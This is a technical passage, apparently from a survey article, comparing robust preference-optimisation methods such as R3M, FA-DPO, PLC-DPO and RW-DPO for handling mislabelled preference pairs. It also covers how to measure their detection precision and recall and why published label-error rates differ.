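The gap is the reward gap or, in DPO, β times the policy margin. With λ = 0.6, the threshold log(1/λ − 1) is −0.41. The example pair has a gap of −0.6, so R3M adds a shift of 0.19, which reduces the pair's gradient weight from 0.65 to 0.60. A pair with a gap of −5 also has a weight of 0.60, compared with 0.99 in DPO. R3M caps the gradient weight of a contradicted pair at λ but never changes the gradient's direction.

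Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, a dataset of 10,000 pairs might have 100 wrong labels and one of 1,000,000 pairs only 1,000, so the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. But hiring more annotators doesn't make them more accurate, and the guarantee doesn't cover datasets whose error rate stays constant as they grow.

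ROPO discards pairs instead. It learns a weight of zero or more for each pair, under a constraint that fixes how much of the data to keep. Discarding pairs can hurt performance when the labels are good. In comparisons by Cho and colleagues, ROPO-trained models won 59.6% of the time on average against DPO after training on UltraFeedback, but only 34.6% after training on Nectar-60k, a relatively clean dataset.

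SelectiveRM, a method for reward models, uses partial matching, which fits the model's preferences to only part of the data and can leave the worst-fitting pairs unmatched. Hölder-DPO changes the shape of the loss so that a pair loses influence again once the model contradicts it strongly enough. Its developers claim that it also locates mislabelled pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) says that Hölder-DPO's theory limits the damage outliers can do but doesn't guarantee that the method finds them.

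FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, predicts from a pair's features how likely annotators are to get it wrong. The features are the length of the two responses, how probable the model finds them and their implicit rewards, each as an average and an absolute difference. A logistic regression turns them into an error probability ε for the pair, and the loss becomes

FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

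At ε = 0.5 the pair has no influence, and above that it pushes the model towards the opposite label. None of the features depends on which response is labelled as chosen, so ε measures how error-prone the pair is, and the same pair with the opposite label would get the same value. To decide whether a particular label is wrong, one has to combine ε with the model's own preference:

P(label reversed) = ε(1 − p) / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

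For the example pair with ε = 0.2, this gives 31%.

Xu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a version of Anthropic's data. A small model trained on it with FA-DPO ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 58.6% for DPO. But they reversed the labels to which a logistic model, based on the same kinds of features as FA-DPO, gave an error probability of at least 0.8. FA-DPO could therefore learn the rule behind the errors, even though they restricted it to the length features in these tests. On UltraFeedback without added reversals, accuracy rose from 68.2% with DPO to 73.1% with FA-DPO, but the win rate was almost the same (66.9% against 67.0%).

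### PLC-DPO: correct, reversed or tied

PLC-DPO, published in August 2026, treats each label as possibly correct, reversed or tied, and mixes three losses accordingly. With the settings that Cho and colleagues use for their main results, it works as follows:

1. Train with ordinary DPO for the first 7% of the updates. Afterwards, raise the maximum strength of the correction gradually from 0 to 0.85.
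2. Compute the policy margins in each batch and update a running mean and variance. Subtract the running mean from each margin and divide by the running standard deviation to get z.
3. Give each pair three scores, where a, b and c are fixed starting weights for the three cases:

   correct: log a + z / 0.55

   reversed: log b − z / 0.55

   tied: log c − |z| / 1.15

4. Exponentiate the scores and divide each by their sum, so that the three resulting weights add up to 1.
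5. Compute the confidence, [(largest weight − 1/3) / (2/3)]^0.8. It is 0 if all three weights are equal and 1 if one case has all the weight. Multiply it by the current maximum strength to get the correction strength s.
6. Update the model on (1 − s) × DPO loss + s × corrected loss. The corrected loss is the weighted average of the loss for the recorded label, the loss for the opposite label and a tie loss, log(1 + e^|β × policy margin|), which is smallest when the margin is 0.

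The update treats the three weights as constants. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by changing how it classifies a pair instead of learning from it.

The example pair has a policy margin of −60. With the average of 20 and standard deviation of 40 from above, its z is (−60 − 20) / 40 = −2. Cho and colleagues don't report the starting weights, so this example uses 80% for correct and 10% each for reversed and tied. The pair's weights are then 0.5% for correct, 99.0% for reversed and 0.5% for tied. The confidence is 0.99 and s is 0.84. In the final mixture, 83% of the weight falls on the opposite label, and most of the remaining 17% comes from the ordinary DPO loss that step 6 keeps.

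The tied case seems to contribute less than the other two. On MultiPref, the average tied weight was 8.1% where the annotators were unanimous and 10.0% where most of them chose a tie. The difference is statistically clear but far too small to sort pairs by. Cho and colleagues also mixed in pairs whose responses had exactly equal scores. A model not trained on these ties gave them a tied weight of 9.4%, compared with 8.4% for other pairs. The reversed weight differed more, at 19.4% for the ties and 12.7% for other pairs, so PLC-DPO would treat many of these ties partly as errors. In the ablations on UltraFeedback, removing the tied case lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reversed case lowered it to 51.6%.

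### RW-DPO: a weight between trusted and reversed

RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each pair a single weight w. The recorded label is assumed to pass on the true preference with probability w and its opposite with probability 1 − w, so

P(recorded label) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w = 1/2 the probability is 50% whatever probabilities the model assigns to the two responses, so the pair has no influence. At w = 0 the label is fully reversed.

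If each pair could choose its weight freely, every contradicted pair would drop to 0, because that makes its label most probable. RW-DPO therefore charges a penalty for distrust. With u = −log w, the penalty is

λu − u² / (2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ² / 2 beyond that

The penalty rises steeply at first, so the weight stays at exactly 1 when the model only mildly contradicts a label. It then flattens, so the penalty for a full reversal is finite. The cut c is how strongly the model must contradict a label before the label's weight falls, and the saturation weight is the weight below which lowering it further adds no penalty. These two settings determine λ = e^c − 1 and a = −log(saturation weight) / λ.

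For language models, the procedure is:

1. Train with ordinary DPO for the first 7% of the updates, with every weight at 1.
2. Divide each policy margin by a robust estimate of the spread, 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation of the 2,000 most recent margins, to get z. Do not subtract the average.
3. If z is 0 or higher, set w to 1.
4. If z is negative, compute the contradiction t = tanh(−z/2), which lies between 0 and 1, and the slope of the penalty at the current weight, k = λ + log(w) / a, or 0 if that is negative. The new weight is the smaller of 1 and k(1 + t) / [2t(1 + k)]. If k is 0, the new weight is 0.
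5. Repeat step 4 until the weight hardly changes.
6. Update the model on −log[w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)].

Luo and colleagues used a cut of 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005, so λ is 1.34 and a is 3.96. If the robust spread in the example is also 40, the pair has z = −60/40 = −1.5 and t = 0.64. The first pass through step 4 lowers its weight to 0.74, and the weight settles at 0.72 after further passes, so the pair still counts in favour of its recorded label, but much less.

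The gradient weights show how differently the methods treat this one pair. Negative numbers push the model towards the opposite label:

| Method | Gradient weight of the example pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.65 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.45 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.98 |
| RW-DPO | 0.23 |
| PLC-DPO | −0.19 |

With these settings RW-DPO cannot reverse any label, because even the strongest contradiction leaves a weight of 0.54. Reversal requires a higher saturation weight. With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, the weight drops to 0 for pairs with z below −1.87. Luo and colleagues recommend such settings when errors are likely to be clear-cut and the aim is to correct them, and the cautious settings when preferences are ambiguous.

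### How a model can confirm its own mistakes

Suppose a model learns to favour long answers during the warm-up and is then trained on a pair whose correct label favours a short one. The policy margin is negative, so PLC-DPO reverses the label. The update pushes the model further towards long answers, which makes the margin even more negative for the next correct label of this kind. In a run of one epoch, each pair appears only once, so the error spreads through similar pairs, while in longer runs the same pair reappears with a more negative margin.

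RW-DPO with the cautious settings is less prone to this problem, because a wrongly flagged pair still trains the model towards its label and can regain some weight, but the problem can still occur. Reversing every label and replacing every weight w by 1 − w leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so a model that treats every label as correct and one that treats every label as wrong can fit the data equally well. Only the penalty and the warm-up favour the first. Luo and colleagues also describe a case in which a minority of reversed labels follows a consistent pattern. DPO partly learns this pattern in the warm-up, and RW-DPO then stays close to it.

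Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO for self-confirmation with 20% of the labels reversed. Only 1.9% of the total correction came in the first fifth of training, when the margins are least reliable, so those margins had little effect. When they extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of the updates, detection hardly changed and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%.

This is reasonable evidence that early chance errors don't compound. But the labels were reversed at random, as in the tests of PerpCorrect, so the result is little evidence of what happens when annotators share a bias. A longer warm-up only gives the model more time to learn such a bias. A harder test would reverse labels according to a rule, such as always favouring the longer response, and check whether the correct labels that contradict the rule lose their weight.

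### How many reversals the methods find

Luo and colleagues first tested detection in a simulation. They represented each response pair as a list of random numbers and used a linear formula to determine the true preference. They then reversed 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only pairs in which the better response would normally win at least 97% of the time.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
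|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Penalised shift, as in R3M | 99% | 35% | 19% |

A pair counts as flagged by RW-DPO if its weight is below 1. PLC-DPO doesn't produce flags, so Luo and colleagues counted a pair as flagged if "reversed" had the largest of the three weights.

RW-DPO achieved its impressive result under favourable conditions. The model had the same form as the formula that generated the preferences, and the settings for every method were chosen using correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. Few developers have that many checked labels. Recall fell to 70% and precision to 83% when labels could also be reversed on less clear-cut pairs, down to those where the better response wins about 82% of the time.

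On a language model, detection was much weaker. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback for two epochs and reversed some of the labels at random:

| Labels reversed | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

Random flags would have a precision of 10, 20 and 30%, so these flags are better than chance. But they miss about 70% of the reversals, and at least half of the flags fall on unreversed labels. Some of those labels were probably wrong from the start, so the true precision may be higher. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, since Luo and colleagues prove that a single label is not enough to reliably detect a reversal when one response is only slightly preferred to the other.

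To measure PLC-DPO's detection, Cho and colleagues instead ranked the pairs by their reversed weight. With 20% of the labels reversed, they report an area under the ROC curve of 0.731, cumulative over the training run. The average reversed weight was 47% for reversed pairs and 20% for the others.

If the scores of reversed and other pairs form two bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.731 corresponds to a recall of about 37% at RW-DPO's false positive rate of 11%. With 20% of labels reversed, precision would be about 45%, which is close to RW-DPO's 40%.

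However, another table in the same paper gives very different results for what Cho and colleagues call hard-pair reversals:

| Labels reversed | Area under the ROC curve | Pairs for which "reversed" has the largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.293 | 26% |
| 10% | 0.368 | 35% |
| 20% | 0.493 | 44% |
| 30% | 0.592 | 50% |

An area below 0.5 is worse than guessing. With 5% of labels reversed, the average reversed weight was 7% for the reversed pairs and 28% for the others. If the pairs in the last column were treated as flagged, precision in the first row would be at most 19%, even if they included every reversal.

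The paper doesn't explain how it chose the hard pairs or why the two figures for 20% differ. The pattern would make sense if the hard pairs were those whose original labels conflicted most with the model. Reversing such a label makes it agree with the model, so the reversed label looks correct, and sometimes it may be. As the share rises, the selection would include more ordinary pairs and the area would increase, as it did. If this is right, 0.731 is the better estimate for random reversals, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

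Luo and colleagues provide another measurement of PLC-DPO, from their own language-model experiment. They calculated how much weight PLC-DPO's loss put on the opposite label of each pair, then asked what share of this correction fell on reversed pairs:

| Labels reversed | PLC-DPO: share of correction on reversed pairs | RW-DPO: share of correction on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% |
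| 20% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% |

PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed pairs exactly as often as if it had spread them at random.

This comparison isn't quite fair. For RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues used the weights applied during the second epoch, when the model had trained on each label once. PLC-DPO doesn't store its weights, so they recomputed them from the final model, which had trained on each label twice and so had more opportunity to memorise the reversals. Cho and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch, and their figure covers the whole run, so most of their scores came from a model that had not yet seen the label. Memorisation could therefore explain much of the gap between 0.731 and chance. Recording PLC-DPO's weights during training in Luo and colleagues' experiment would show whether it does.

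### Better models despite weak detection

The same experiment measured how good the trained models were. A public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared their responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model that DPO had trained on the original labels, also for two epochs. At 50%, the two are equally good:

| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average of 10–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
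| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 40.7% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 36.8% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 54.1% |

DPO's win rate falls steadily, and rDPO recovers only part of the loss even though it was given the true share of reversed labels. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO stay above 50% throughout. The difference between these two is negligible, since with 30% of labels reversed, the standard deviation between training runs was 1.8 points for PLC-DPO and 2.9 for RW-DPO.

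If PLC-DPO's corrections fell at random on reversed and unreversed pairs, its win rate cannot have held up because it found reversed labels. That measurement may be too pessimistic, but RW-DPO concentrated its corrections on reversed pairs much more, and its win rate was no better for it. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. The win rates are therefore evidence that the methods train better models, as rated by this judge, but only weak evidence that they detect wrong labels.

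One possible explanation is that they reverse other labels that conflict with the judge's preferences. Cho and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-V2 disagreed with 22.9% of the original UltraFeedback labels in a held-out sample. PLC-DPO's reversed weight predicted these disagreements with an area under the curve of 0.779, better than it predicted injected reversals. Reversing such labels should raise the win rate when the same reward model is the judge, whether or not the labels were wrong.

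Another explanation is that both methods speed up training, which could happen even if every label were correct. They weaken or reverse the pairs that oppose the direction in which the model is already moving, so it moves further in the same number of steps. After one epoch on the original labels, DPO had a win rate of 37.8% against the two-epoch reference, while PLC-DPO had 48.5% and RW-DPO 48.8%, so both had nearly reached in one epoch what DPO reached in two.

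PLC-DPO and RW-DPO were not yet robust after one epoch. As the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 44.8% to 32.6% and RW-DPO's from 46.2% to 31.6%. These differences disappeared only in the second epoch. Luo and colleagues attribute this to sharper margins, and report that RW-DPO's precision rose from 17–42% to 24–50%. But their one-epoch runs used a looser cutoff of 0.5, which may account for part of the improvement.

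The correcting methods did less well on ranking accuracy. With 30% of the training labels reversed, DPO had an accuracy of 65.3% on held-out pairs with their original labels, compared with 61.0% for PLC-DPO and 61.2% for RW-DPO. cDPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, but the lowest win rate. Between the end of the first epoch and the end of the second, accuracy at this noise level fell by 3.1 points for PLC-DPO and 1.8 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.6 for DPO. This would be expected if the models had confirmed some of their own mistakes, although the original labels are imperfect too. The lower accuracy also means that the finished model's policy margin is a poorer detector of wrong labels than the win rate would suggest.

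Changing the judge affects the ranking of the methods more than their gain over DPO. Cho and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and a model with 7 billion parameters. PLC-DPO beat DPO on 56.8% of 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2 and 61.3% of the 80 Vicuna prompts. ROPO, which only discards pairs, reached 56.5% and 55.0%. On the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, reversing labels therefore had no measurable advantage over discarding pairs.

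Each paper also evaluates its own method. Luo and colleagues used PLC-DPO's benchmark and evaluation code with its developers' released settings, which makes their comparison more credible. But they chose the cutoff for RW-DPO using one of the runs that count towards its results. An independent test could separate the effect of detection from the other effects by applying a method's corrections only to pairs whose labels the experimenters had not reversed. If the win rate stayed at 54%, the gain would not come from the reversed labels the method had found.

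## Measuring how many flags are right and how many errors are found

The trained model's quality is weak evidence of good detection, as PLC-DPO's win rates showed. Measuring detection itself requires pairs whose true labels are known. Experimenters commonly get these by reversing labels at random, reversing them according to a bias, having people re-read pairs without seeing the label, or treating a stronger model's labels as correct.

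### Injected reversals

Reversing labels at random is the easiest test to run. The experimenter knows which labels were reversed, can reverse thousands of them, and can calculate recall and the false positive rate at any threshold.

Labels reversed at random are easier to find than annotators' real errors, because random reversals fall on clear-cut pairs as often as on close ones, whereas annotators mostly err on close ones. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are clear-cut and half are close, and a detector finds 90% of the wrong labels on clear-cut pairs and 50% of those on close pairs. Random reversals fall evenly on both halves, so the measured recall is 70%. But if annotators mislabelled 2% of the clear-cut pairs and 24% of the close ones, about 92% of their errors are on close pairs, and the detector's recall is only 53%. Luo and colleagues saw a similar drop in their simulation, where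 RW-DPO's recall fell from 95% to 70% once the reversals extended to less clear-cut pairs.

Reversing labels at random also leaves most labels correct on every kind of question, whereas real annotators may get most medical questions wrong.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) present SelectiveRM, the partial-matching method, as a remedy for errors whose probability depends on the example. But they describe the noise in their tests only by one reversal rate for each class, between 5% and 20%. If the reversals are random within each class, the tests are evidence that the method withstands random errors, but not that it withstands the errors it was designed for.

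Reversals that follow a bias are more realistic in this respect. The length and sycophancy tests of Min and colleagues can expose a detector that fails when errors have a pattern. But the result applies only to the bias the experimenters chose, and preparing a detector for that bias, as the matched trusted sets did, can give it an advantage.

Subtle biases are also hard to inject. In the sycophancy test, Min and colleagues reversed labels where the language models, on average, rated the chosen response less sycophantic than the rejected one by under 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. On 100 responses, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with those of two researchers, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. Some of the reversals therefore probably favoured a response that wasn't more sycophantic. This may be one reason the influence score did worse in this test than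 in the length test.

Both kinds of injection start from labels that already contain errors. Reversing a wrong label makes it right, while a wrong label that the experimenter leaves alone counts as correct in the results. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 labels are wrong and an experimenter reverses 200 at random. About 26 of these 200 were wrong before and are now right, so the injection produces 174 wrong labels. Another 104 wrong labels remain among the 800 that the experimenter didn't touch. A perfect detector would flag exactly these 278 pairs, but the experimenter would calculate:

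- a recall of 174/200, or 87%
- a precision of 174/278, or 63%
- a false positive rate of 104/800, or 13%

With only 50 injected reversals, the perfect detector's measured precision would be 26%. Low precision in such a test can therefore mean that the detector is bad or that it has found errors already in the data. Cho and colleagues likewise warn that the pairs they left unchanged in their own test can contain natural errors and ambiguous cases. People can find out which explanation is right by reading a sample of the apparent false positives.

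Pan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by choosing three datasets in which Cleanlab, the open-source package for confident learning, had flagged few examples. They treated the labels in these datasets as correct, so the reliability of their results depends on Cleanlab having missed few errors.

### Precision depends on the error rate

Let e be the share of pairs with reversed labels, R the recall and F the false positive rate. The detector correctly flags a share eR of the whole dataset and wrongly flags a share (1 − e)F, so

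precision = eR / (eR + (1 − e)F)

The table shows the precision of a detector with a recall of 80%, for two false positive rates:

| Labels reversed | Precision at F = 20% | Precision at F = 33.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 6.56% | 22% | 14% |
| 13% | 37% | 26% |
| 25% | 57% | 44% |

The first row gives the share of labels that Min and colleagues reversed in their length test, and the second gives the share that their readers found wrong among random original pairs. The last column uses the influence score's actual false positive rate in the length test, which is considerably higher than 20%.

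If the influence score found original errors as easily as injected ones, a developer whose dataset had 13% wrong labels would have to read about 40% of it to find 80% of the errors. Reading pairs at random, they would have to read 80%, so the detector would halve the work. This saving is useful, but much smaller than a reader might expect from an area under the curve of 0.80.

The error rate explains why RW-DPO's precision about doubled as Luo and colleagues reversed more labels, although its recall hardly changed. Writing the formula in terms of odds separates the error rate from the detector's own performance:

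odds that a flag is right = e / (1 − e) × R / F

The first factor depends only on the dataset, while the second depends on the detector, its threshold and the kind of error.

In the human survey by Min and colleagues, the odds that a label was wrong were 47 to 38 among the top 100 pairs for the short-answer trusted set and 13 to 69 among the random pairs, so the ratio R/F is about 6.6. For the less sycophantic trusted set, the ratio is only 2.7, so that ranking seems to have been worse, although its top 100 contained more errors. With samples this small, the difference between the ratios could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

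### Estimating recall by re-reading pairs

Blind human re-reading tests a detector on real errors. To estimate precision, people reread a random sample of the flagged pairs, or all of them if there are few. Recall is harder to estimate because it also requires knowing how many errors the detector missed.

A random sample from the whole dataset gives a rough estimate of the share of errors found. If 13% of the 15,000 pairs in the first dataset are mislabelled, there are about 1,950 errors, and the 47 that readers found among the top 100 are 2.4% of them. Correcting the top 100 would therefore leave almost all of the errors in place. A list of 100 pairs could contain at most 5.1% of the errors, so the low share isn't a failure of the ranking.

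The estimate is also uncertain, because 13 errors in a random sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 21%. So the dataset could contain between about 1,200 and 3,150 errors, and the recall of the top 100 could be between 1.5% and 4%. Estimating an error rate of 13% to within three percentage points would take a random sample of about 480 pairs.

For a new dataset, an auditor can sample the flagged and unflagged pairs separately:

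1. Run the detector and split the dataset into flagged and unflagged pairs.
2. Draw a random sample from each group. Mix the two samples, and hide both the labels and the flags from the readers.
3. Let the readers choose the better response, call the pair a tie or reject both responses. Count a label as wrong only if they clearly prefer the response it rejects.
4. Multiply the share of wrong labels in each sample by the size of its group.
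5. Divide the estimated number of errors in the flagged group by the estimated total.

Suppose a detector flags 3,000 of 15,000 pairs. The readers find 80 wrong labels among 200 flagged pairs and 25 among 400 unflagged ones. The flagged group then contains about 1,200 errors (40% of 3,000) and the unflagged group about 750 (6.25% of 12,000). Precision is 40%, recall is 1,200/1,950, or 62%, and the error rate of the whole dataset is 13%.

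The uncertainty depends mainly on how many errors the readers find. If they find x₁ errors in n₁ flagged pairs and x₂ errors in n₂ unflagged pairs, then

standard error of log(R / (1 − R)) ≈ √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

Here this is 0.21, which gives a 95% interval for recall of 51% to 71%. With the same error shares, other sample sizes would give these intervals:

| Flagged pairs read | Unflagged pairs read | 95% interval for recall |
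|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 42% to 78% |
| 200 | 400 | 51% to 71% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 54% to 68% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 57% to 66% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged pairs, because errors are rare there and each one found represents many others. Even if readers found no wrong labels in a sample of 100 unflagged pairs, up to about 3% of all unflagged pairs could still be mislabelled. That would be 360 missed errors, and recall could be as low as 77%.

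A single random sample of 600 pairs would estimate recall about as well as the separate samples of 200 and 400 in the example, but it would estimate precision less well because it would contain only about 120 flagged pairs. Separate samples also guarantee enough flagged pairs when the detector flags only 1 or 2% of the dataset.

Readers' mistakes also distort the recall estimate. If readers wrongly reject 3% of correct labels in the example, the error count rises by about 340 in the unflagged group but only about 50 in the flagged group, and estimated recall drops from 62% to 54%. A second reader can check the unflagged pairs that the first reader called mislabelled, only about 36 in a sample of 400.

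### Agreement with a stronger model

A stronger model can check every pair in a dataset, which avoids the problem of small samples. The difficulty is that a disagreement between the model and the label doesn't show which of them is wrong. If the model is right on a share a of the pairs, and its mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes, then

disagreement = e × a + (1 − e) × (1 − a)

Solving for the error rate gives

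e = (disagreement + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report a baseline accuracy of 74.7% for GPT-4o on Anthropic-HH, measured against the human labels, so the model disagrees with 25.3% of them. If GPT-4o is right on 80% of pairs, about 9% of the labels are wrong, and if it is right on 90%, about 19% are. If it is right on 83%, the estimate matches the 13% that human readers found. Because the estimate depends so heavily on GPT-4o's accuracy, using it requires measuring that accuracy on re-read pairs from the same dataset.

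GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 2.6 points lower than GPT-4o's, so it would have flagged more labels as wrong in the same data. This is a good reason not to treat a disagreement rate as an error rate. If the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators', the disagreement rate is an upper limit on the error rate, provided that most labels are right and the model is right more often than wrong. But if the model and annotators both prefer confident answers, they agree on wrong labels, and the true error rate can be higher than the disagreement rate.

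The same caution applies when a detector is tested against a model's verdicts. Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO against the verdicts of Skywork-Reward-V2 and reported a range of 0.766 to 0.791 for the area under the curve. The range is narrow because they had 8,000 pairs, but it doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the reward model's verdicts are right.

*RLTHF* uses disagreement in the opposite direction, treating the human labels as the truth and checking GPT-4o's labels against them. GPT-4o labelled the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels was used to rank the pairs by reward gap. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human labels fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom, as it should if low gaps point to errors. These errors arose naturally, and there were far more of them than a human audit could provide. However, they were a language model's mistakes, which may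 differ from those of tired or careless annotators, and some of the human labels were surely wrong.

### Why published error rates differ

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels differ widely, even for the same dataset:

| Dataset | What the estimate counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, helpfulness | Labels that readers judged wrong in a random 100 | 13% | Min and colleagues |
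| Anthropic-HH, "helpful-online" part | Labels that readers judged wrong in a random 100 | 33% | Min and colleagues |
| Anthropic-HH | Pairs with a negative mean gap from ten reward models | about 25% | Wang and colleagues |
| Anthropic-HH | Pairs on which GPT-4o contradicts the label | 25.3% | Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues |
| Anthropic-HH | Examples flagged by Cleanlab | 38.97% | Pan and colleagues |
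| UltraFeedback | Examples flagged by Cleanlab | 6.09% | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | Pairs on which Skywork-Reward-V2 contradicts the label | 22.9% | Cho and colleagues |

Only the first two rows are direct estimates of the error rate. The other rows count flags or disagreements, which include false positives and leave out missed errors. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% would flag 28% of the pairs in a dataset where 13% of the labels are wrong. The 25% from the reward models is therefore compatible with the readers' 13%.

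The readers' two error rates differ by more than chance would explain, with 95% intervals of about 8 to 21% and 25 to 43%, so no single rate describes all of Anthropic's data. Min and colleagues chose the "helpful-online" part for the sycophancy test because they expected more sycophancy from models with extensive preference training. The error rates may differ because better models give answers that are harder to tell apart, although the readers declared fewer ties in that part.

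The *RLTHF* experiments, however, give some evidence against a high rate of unpredictable errors. Their final reward model matched 91.8% of the human labels in its Anthropic-HH test set. If more than about 8% of those labels had been wrong in unpredictable ways, a model would not be expected to score that high. Either many of the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, or the test set had a lower error rate than the pairs that the readers checked.

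The Cleanlab figure of 38.97% is probably far too high. Pan and colleagues define their task on single responses, not pairs, and they count 321,600 examples in Anthropic-HH. The public training set has about 161,000 pairs, so they seem to have counted each response separately. They don't explain how they labelled the responses, but the obvious way would be to put the chosen ones in one class and the rejected ones in another.

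Classifying each response separately as "chosen" or "rejected" would produce many flags even if no labels were wrong, because a good response can lose to a better one. Suppose that all labels are right and that the classifier is given the exact quality of each response, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A response with a quality of 0.7 beats a random rival 70% of the time, so the classifier predicts "chosen", but 30% of such responses were rejected. Across all responses, the classifier's predictions contradict 25% of the labels. Confident learning has stricter thresholds but would still flag 11%.

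Real classifiers are much less informative about quality. If the classifier's probabilities ranged only from 45% to 55%, confident learning would flag 46% of the responses in this example. A high share of flagged responses can therefore mean that the classifier is almost uninformative. Pan and colleagues report an even higher share, 47.77%, for Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit responses. This does not show that nearly half of its labels are errors.

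The low figures in the same table have a different problem. For UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues converted each response's overall score into a label for high or low quality. (They give the cutoff as the mean in one place and the median in another.) If the cutoff is 6 and two responses have scores of 8 and 7 but deserve 7 and 8, the preference label is reversed, but both responses are still correctly labelled high quality. The 6.09% for UltraFeedback is therefore not an estimate of reversed preference labels, and it doesn't contradict the 22.9% from Skywork-Reward-V2. If that reward model is right on 80 to 90% of the pairs and its mistakes are independent, about 5 to 16% of the preference labels are wrong. The same objection applies to Cleanlab's low figures for HelpSteer (3.58%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (1.44%), which also come from scores.

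*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* takes an indirect approach that doesn't require judging individual labels. The researchers reversed 30% of the labels at random and measured how much of its best accuracy a reward model kept. Across four base models, it kept 79 to 93% for Anthropic-HH, 85 to 94% for SafeRLHF, 92 to 95% for LMSYS (preferences from a public chatbot comparison site) and 93 to 95% for UltraFeedback. Accuracy should fall further on a dataset that already has more errors, because the reversals leave it closer to 50% wrong, the point at which the labels carry no information. Reversing 30% of the labels raises the share that are wrong from 5% to about 32%, or from 25% to 40%.

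This measure can rank datasets only roughly. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, which is 71% of a best accuracy of 70% but only 56% of a best accuracy of 90%. A dataset that is hard to predict therefore looks more tolerant than it is. The results also varied widely between models. On Anthropic-HH, Llama 2 7B kept 79% of its accuracy, while its chat version kept 93%. Part of Anthropic-HH had been used to train the chat version, which may explain some of this difference.

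The researchers also observed that the predicted probabilities for Anthropic-HH and LMSYS collapsed towards 50% faster than for the other two datasets, and they suggest that Anthropic-HH may have more label noise to begin with. LMSYS doesn't fit this interpretation well, because its probabilities collapsed quickly while its accuracy held up about as well as UltraFeedback's. The two responses in an Anthropic-HH pair are also more alike than those in UltraFeedback, so the predictions could be uncertain because of near ties rather than wrong labels.

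## Errors that a score cannot tell from close calls, disagreement or shared bias

Better models and larger audits would reduce the uncertainty in these estimates. But a detector with only one label per pair would still miss some errors and flag some correct labels, even if it had an exact measure of how strongly annotators prefer one response to the other.

### What one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues derive this limit in the theory behind RW-DPO. They assume that the detector is given each pair's true margin, d, which is the log-odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other. (A reward gap estimates d, as does β times the policy margin in DPO.) In their model, the annotator's judgement follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and the dataset records this judgement, or its opposite if the label is reversed.

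At a margin of 2, an unreversed label favours the stronger response 88% of the time and a reversed label 12% of the time. If both kinds of label are equally common, the best strategy is to treat a label as reversed whenever it contradicts the margin. The chance of misjudging a label is then

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

or 27% at a margin of 1, 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4. A cleverer method cannot improve on this, because the label and the margin are all the evidence there is.

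Finding every reversal gets harder as the dataset grows, because each extra pair is another chance to make a mistake. Among n pairs with the same large margin |d|, the expected number of mistakes is about n × exp(−|d|). This is below one only if the margin exceeds log n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 pairs and 13.8 for a million. At a margin of 9.2, annotators would prefer the weaker response about once in 10,000 judgements, and few real pairs are that clear. But developers rarely need to find every reversal. If they can accept misjudging 1.8% of labels, a margin of 4 is enough for a dataset of any size.

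### When a flag is more likely right than wrong

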